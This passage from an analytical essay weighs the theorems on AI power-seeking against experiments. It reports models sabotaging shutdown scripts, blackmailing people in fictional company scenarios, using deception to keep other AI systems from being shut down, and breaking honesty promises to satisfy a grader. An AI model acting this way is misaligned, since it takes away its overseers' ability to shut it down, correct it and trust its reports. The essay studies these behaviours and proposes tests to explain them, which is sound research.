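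Turner's other reason is about the word "reward". In the methods used to train most language models, the reward for an answer determines how strongly training adjusts the network towards or away from giving such answers. This does not require the network to represent the reward or to want it. A trained network may have goals, but whether it does depends on what is inside it, and a list of possible reward functions need not be a list of the goals it could have.

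Turner's change of mind counts against the theorems only as far as the reasons behind it are good. The objection about reward is strongest against the claim that a system will pursue the reward function its developers used. The theorems don't depend on that claim, but they do require the system to choose as if it were maximising some function, and Turner argues that nobody should take this for granted. Turner also didn't conclude that AI was safe. The 2024 essay lists several worries, including people building AI systems that pursue large projects on their own. In the discussion that followed, Turner said that long training on rewards for achieving outcomes could be a very bad idea. Turner also told Krakovna that the probability of power-seeking was still reasonably large.

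### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions is never a sound way to predict what training will produce. But he said the arguments he had in mind count the ways to implement a function, such as the different network parameter settings or programs that compute it.

Counting programs gives a very different result from counting functions, because a simple function has far more implementations than a complicated one. Suppose that every program is 20 bits long and that it takes 5 bits to specify a straight line through some data points. The remaining 15 bits can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs draw the line. Suppose that 100 wiggly curves also pass through the points, and that each takes 15 bits to specify. Each curve then has only 2⁵ = 32 programs, which makes 3,200 for all of them. The line is only one of the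 101 functions, but 91% of the programs draw it.

A count of this kind therefore predicts that networks will generalise, and the parody doesn't refute it. Turner noted some evidence that the share of parameter settings implementing a function is a good predictor of how often training finds it. Hubinger also thinks there is a valid argument from instrumental convergence, provided it counts algorithms.

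But the power-seeking theorems don't count algorithms, and it would be hard to adapt them because the swap argument pairs goals that can differ enormously in simplicity. Suppose a game has 1,000 possible screens, 100 of which show a coin, and a goal gives 1 to those screens and 0 to the rest. Its orbit has more than 10¹³⁹ members. "Screens with a coin" is a short description, but almost every other member needs a list of 100 unrelated screens. A count of programs would give nearly every one of these goals negligible weight compared with the coin goal, so it would hardly matter that most of them favour some action.

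The simple goals might still favour keeping options open, since an agent that wants coins usually has to stay in the game to get them. But the pairing doesn't show this, so it would need a separate argument. Hubinger accepts that it is difficult to draw conclusions about something like deception from facts about parameter settings. His critics replied that the claim that more settings lead to scheming than to honest behaviour is empirical and could easily be false. They asked for the argument, and nobody in the discussion produced a calculation for a real network.

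### How far training reaches into new situations

Experiments can test directly whether training changes what a system does in situations unlike those it trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas. They averaged the results of three tests that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

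The first and most obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much training data of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of quite different conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, but the AI takes no actions and is under no threat itself. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's published statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

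In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that training treats all outcomes a system hasn't encountered as interchangeable. If it did, training a model on advice to users about their dilemmas would have no effect on whether it blackmails someone. The original misbehaviour also didn't look like the result of a goal picked at random from those compatible with training. Kutasov and colleagues think that the earlier safety training had a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the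 scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation, but it is hard to see why a count of possible goals would depend on the name.

The same study suggests that training has limits. Training on cases resembling the tests improved test scores without reducing misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training. A low score can therefore mean that developers have removed the tested behaviour but not its cause. Kutasov and colleagues also measured the models' behaviour rather than their goals, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour on a limited set of tests.

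They also acknowledge that most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and that there is no systematic evidence about how the methods will work as models become more capable. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. The experiments show that good behaviour can spread well beyond the training data, but they don't establish how far it would spread in a system with a real chance of taking control.

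CoinRun is a simpler example of the same influence. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recalled that Langosco and colleagues stopped the agent from running to the end of the level by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels. A vast number of reward functions fit those levels but don't depend on the coin anywhere else, yet the agent learned to go for the coin.

### What a justified distribution over goals would need

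Turning a count of possible goals into a probability has to start with the process that produces the agents. That process includes the network's design, starting weights, training data and learning algorithm, as well as the developers' decision about which systems to release. If 10% of trained systems would resist shutdown, and testing rejects 80% of these and 5% of the others, about 2.3% of the released systems would resist. If the resisters can hide their intentions, so that testing rejects only 5% of them too, the figure stays at 10%.

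The distribution would have to be over goals described in terms that the system responds to, such as coins or corners, because under any other description the modeller can change the answer by splitting a state in two. It would have to connect what a system values in training with what it values elsewhere. The maze and advice experiments show that this connection is strong, but the uniform draw omits it. The distribution would also have to include how strongly systems prefer some outcomes to others, since Tarsney's results show that forecasts can depend on this. It should give some probability to systems with no stable goal, because a theorem about goal-directed agents may not apply to them.

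A distribution that met these requirements would still need testing, and Turner's prediction about the maze is a good example to follow. Researchers would state in advance how systems will behave in situations unlike their training, then check. They would have to repeat this as systems became more capable, because a distribution that fits a mouse in a maze may not fit an agent that can make long plans and detect when people are testing it.

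A less demanding approach may be possible, because the theorems require only a limit on w, the factor by which training favours goals that accept shutdown over the goals matched with them. In a small environment, researchers could estimate w by training thousands of agents from different starting weights and recording how often they end up with each goal. For a language model, it is hard even to say what the matching goals would be, because they are formed by swapping states, and nobody has a list of the states that such a model's goals distinguish.

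## Whether the behaviour of trained systems confirms the theorems

Nobody can list the goals that a language model might have, but researchers can put a model in a situation where it could avoid shutdown or gain power and see what it does. In such tests, some trained systems resist shutdown or gather power. The tests also bear on a separate question, whether systems do this for the reason the theorems give, which is that a system can reach more of the outcomes it might value if it keeps running.

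An observation supports that explanation only if rival explanations make it less likely. If a rival explanation makes it just as likely that a model will sabotage its shutdown, seeing the model do so doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, however alarming the behaviour is.

Three explanations other than the theorems are often given for apparent power-seeking in trained models. A model may imitate human writing, which is full of people fighting for their lives and machines that refuse to be switched off. It may misinterpret ambiguous instructions. Or training may have rewarded it so consistently for finishing tasks that it tries to overcome any obstacle to finishing them.

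### Sabotaging a shutdown script

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems. A model solved a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that the next request would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Their paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the script to finish the problems.

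Stricter instructions reduced resistance in most models but didn't end it. In one version, Palisade told the models that they must allow the shutdown and that this took priority over any other instruction. OpenAI's o3 still sometimes interfered, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. To the researchers' surprise, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which sets the general rules for a session, than when it was in the user's message.

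The number of options can't explain these differences. Grok 4 could reach the same outcomes whichever instruction it had, and moving an instruction from one message to another adds no new outcomes. The thirteen models also behaved very differently when given the same choice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of them might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results directly support the first claim, but supporting the second requires further assumptions about what goals future systems will have.

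### When the instructions are clear

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt Palisade's environment and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. The team ran 1,000 episodes under each condition and counted the model as compliant only if its next action was the request that would shut it down. Even pausing to save its answers counted as a failure, so the rates aren't comparable with Palisade's.

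| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice arrives in the middle of the task, without any earlier warning | 7% |
| The user warns that a notice may come and says that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user adds that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The user also says that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
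| The shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 samples each. In the third condition, the team made two changes at once, setting the priority and telling the model exactly how to comply. They made the second change because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept shutdown.

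Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these episodes it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the original behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and that the environment has too many confounding factors to be good evidence of a survival drive. Palisade's clarified prompts had not eliminated resistance, and the team found them less effective than its own prompts when it tested them in its environment. This fits the view that small changes of wording matter a great deal.

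The perfect compliance rates don't refute the theorems. If an agent cares only about solving some maths problems, it has no preference about shutdown once it has handed in the answers, and the theorems exclude such ties. If it cares most about obeying the instruction with the highest priority, shutdown is its best outcome, which the theorems allow for a minority of agents.

The results count against the belief that each trained model has lasting goals of its own that are as likely to favour one outcome as another. With three other outcomes in reach, as in the hub example, a patient agent of this kind would accept shutdown only a quarter of the time. But the 1,000 episodes all come from one trained model, so they measure one set of goals precisely instead of sampling 1,000 sets. Three models complied. If their goals were independent draws, the chance that all three would favour shutdown would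 be 1 in 64. They aren't independent, since two of the models come from the same company and all three had broadly similar training, so the true chance is higher. The models may also have complied because they treated the situation as a test.

One commenter on the post objected that a model which resists shutdown because it would otherwise fail at its task is following exactly the logic of instrumental convergence, and that its obedience to a clear order shows only that it gives orders more weight than the task. One of the researchers distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, which is a response to one task and the facts of one situation, from general instrumental convergence, which would be a tendency, acquired in training, for a model to preserve itself whenever it had the choice. He thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results. The commenter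 replied that there is no separate general kind, because a model only has to think harder to see that the same means serve many tasks.

The commenter is right that sabotage in the middle of a task is instrumental reasoning. But a system can't finish a maths quiz after it has been switched off, and that is clear without a theorem. The theorems make a further claim about most goals, which an experiment can't test when the researchers supply only one goal.

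### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments of 2025 come closer to the general kind. Models worked as agents in fictional companies and either met an obstacle to their assigned goal or learned that the company planned to replace them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) repeats Anthropic's report that models from every major developer it tested showed some willingness to do harm. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

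Anthropic also varied the pressure on the models, and some blackmailed people when the only pressure was the threat of replacement. Explicit warnings against causing harm did not reliably stop them. An unfinished task is therefore a less convincing explanation here than in Palisade's experiments. Imitation is more convincing, because the scenarios read like thrillers and Kutasov and colleagues found signs that Claude was drawing on stories about AI when it misbehaved in such tests.

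Prompt wording also seems to matter. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves when prompts didn't stress how important their goals were. The team added that businesses hardly ever use prompts that do. The theorems concern systems that choose according to how they value outcomes, so it makes sense that emphasising a goal would bring out the behaviour. But if ordinary instructions don't have this effect, we can learn little from the theorems about most current uses of these models.

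In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that newer models also protect one another. According to the OECD's summary, *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and others used deception to prevent another AI system's shutdown without being told to. Song, who led the team, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention the importance of completing goals. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a system with which its past interactions had been good.

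The theorems don't easily explain why a model would protect another system from shutdown, because that shutdown leaves the model's own options largely unchanged unless it needs the other system's help. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be reproducing patterns in human data, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If imitation can lead a model to protect others, it can presumably lead a model to protect itself, so self-protection alone is weak evidence for the mechanism the theorems describe.

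A model can also inherit the behaviour from another model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers, which often come from a "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that committed blackmail in Anthropic's scenario after only initial training on text and SFT. They found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. They concluded that the behaviour came largely from the teacher. This doesn't explain where the teacher got it, but it means that blackmail by several models may not be independent evidence.

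### A benchmark followed through training

If reinforcement learning makes systems better at pursuing goals, one might expect it to make them more inclined to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this with InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark of 76 tasks. The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as instrumental at 0.5 or above.

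They applied the benchmark to sixteen stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, 25% of its answers counted as instrumental, rising to 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last phase was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. The rate peaked at 46% after 200 steps of this phase, then fell to 12% in the released model. In a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 36% after fine-tuning to 22% at the end of training.

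The overall decline is probably real. Thirteen tasks counted as instrumental only after fine-tuning and three only in the final model. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues also found that the harmful tone of some prompts didn't account for the trend. The peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that stage. The average score also fell much less than the rate did, from 0.30 to 0.22.

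This result doesn't support Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that better training methods would strengthen the tendency to seek power, but it is only weak evidence against it. The benchmark records whether a model's text contains a certain kind of reasoning, which Alparslan and colleagues don't take as proof of an underlying goal. No task varies the number of outcomes the model can reach. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have affected the trend if later versions reasoned for longer and ran out of space.

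### When reward becomes the goal

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured a change inside one training run more directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like a model that has the developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

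Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They used documents because a model might treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

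They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership. When the documents were about a conflict between two other authorities, the effect changed little during training, so the models hadn't simply become more impressionable. In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

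These figures bear on the retargetability theorem if we treat the model's belief about which outcome the grader rewards as the theorem's parameter. The early version usually kept its promise under both beliefs, so swapping the belief didn't reverse its choice. The late version usually broke the promise under one belief and kept it under the other. In this environment, reinforcement learning therefore made the model retargetable through that belief. That supports Turner and Tadepalli's premise that training makes systems easier to retarget. It doesn't test their conclusion, because the model chose between only two outcomes and neither left it with more options than the other.

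The finding also weakens Turner's earlier objection that training need not make a system want reward. That remains true in general, but training seems to have produced something close to a desire for reward in these versions of o3. A reward-seeker isn't automatically a power-seeker, though, since it should accept shutdown if it believes that the grader rewards doing so. Højmark and colleagues worry more about situations in which nobody is grading or the grader has lost its leverage, and about a system that tries to seize control of the grading itself. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and instrumental convergence describes the second.

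The effect may not be general. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3 and didn't find it.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Reward-seeking could grow during training because it is useful in many tasks. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and test it on several training set-ups.

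An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and explores this hypothesis with a toy model. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. Training strengthens whichever approach scores better. Each approach improves with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments.

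In an extreme case, local skills don't carry over between environments at all and reasoning about reward carries over completely. If 1,000 training updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, each local skill can get at most 100 of them, or at most 2 if there are 500 environments. Reasoning about reward can build on all 1,000 in both cases. According to the post, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

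This depends on assumptions that the post calls strong and unrealistic. Reward-seeking has to give an advantage on average and carry over at least as well as local skills do. In the model, the two approaches also improve separately, although the post notes that reward-seeking would win more easily if it benefited from better local skills. One commenter noted that the model leaves out the resources needed to learn and use each approach.

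According to a footnote, much of the analysis would also apply to instrumental power-seeking, or to any other habit of thought that earns reward in enough of the training. This suggests a different way for systems to become power-seeking from the one in the theorems. The theorems are about how many possible goals favour an option, whereas the models of training are about which of a system's existing habits earn reward. If gaining access or resources helped in many training tasks, a system could learn to do so regardless of what most possible goals favour. If it rarely helped, or developers penalised it, the system would not learn the habit. Extra resources seldom help to solve a maths problem, so on this account there was little reason to expect OLMo's training to make it seek power.

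The toy model predicts how a trait changes when developers add environments, and researchers can test this by training the same system twice, once with the added environments and once without. But the theorems would be true whatever the result, and testing their relevance requires a different experiment.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Such a test would have two parts. In the first, researchers would keep each system's goals and instructions the same and change only how many outcomes it could reach by staying on. Suppose there are many systems and each outcome, including shutdown, is equally likely to be a given system's favourite. Then half of the systems should avoid shutdown when there is one alternative to it, 75% when there are three, and 90% when there are nine. In the second part, researchers would keep the outcomes the same and change which one each system valued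 most. The goals would have to come from training, since putting them in the prompt would change the instructions. Researchers would tell every system clearly that shutdown is permitted but not required.

| Explanation | More outcomes available by staying on | Shutdown becomes the system's favourite outcome | A neutral name replaces "shutdown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorems' mechanism | More systems avoid shutdown | The system chooses shutdown | No change |
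| Imitated text | Little change | The system may still resist | Resistance falls |
| Ambiguous instructions | No change | No change | Little change |
| A habit of finishing tasks | No change, if the task stays the same | The system resists while its task is unfinished | No change |

The second part is necessary because a system that picked outcomes at random would also avoid shutdown more often as the number of alternatives grew but, unlike the systems in the theorems, would keep doing so even when shutdown became its favourite outcome. A further check, adapted from Thorstad's Dreamland, would make the extra outcomes reachable only through shutdown. A system with a survival drive should still stay on, whereas under the theorems' mechanism most systems should switch themselves off.

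If the researchers choose the goals, however, success proves little, because the result follows from arithmetic. If they divide the systems' goals evenly among four outcomes, including shutdown, systems that pursue their goals competently will avoid shutdown 75% of the time. A more informative experiment would train many systems on ordinary work, let their goals develop, and then vary the number of outcomes. Suppose that 60% avoided shutdown when there were three alternatives to it. This would fit a bias in training that made each goal favouring shutdown twice as likely as each of the others, since 3/(3 + 2) = 60%. With nine alternatives and the same bias, the share should rise to 9/(9 + 2), or about 82%. If it stayed at 60%, the number of options would not be driving the behaviour.

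This version needs hundreds of separately trained systems, because repeated trials with one system sample only one set of goals. With 400 systems in each condition, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Training that many is feasible for small agents but very expensive for large language models.

Nobody appears to have run either version on language models. Højmark and colleagues came closest to the second part by changing what a model believed its grader rewarded while keeping the choice itself the same. Google DeepMind's team changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown. Neither group varied how many outcomes each choice could lead to, the quantity the theorems are about.
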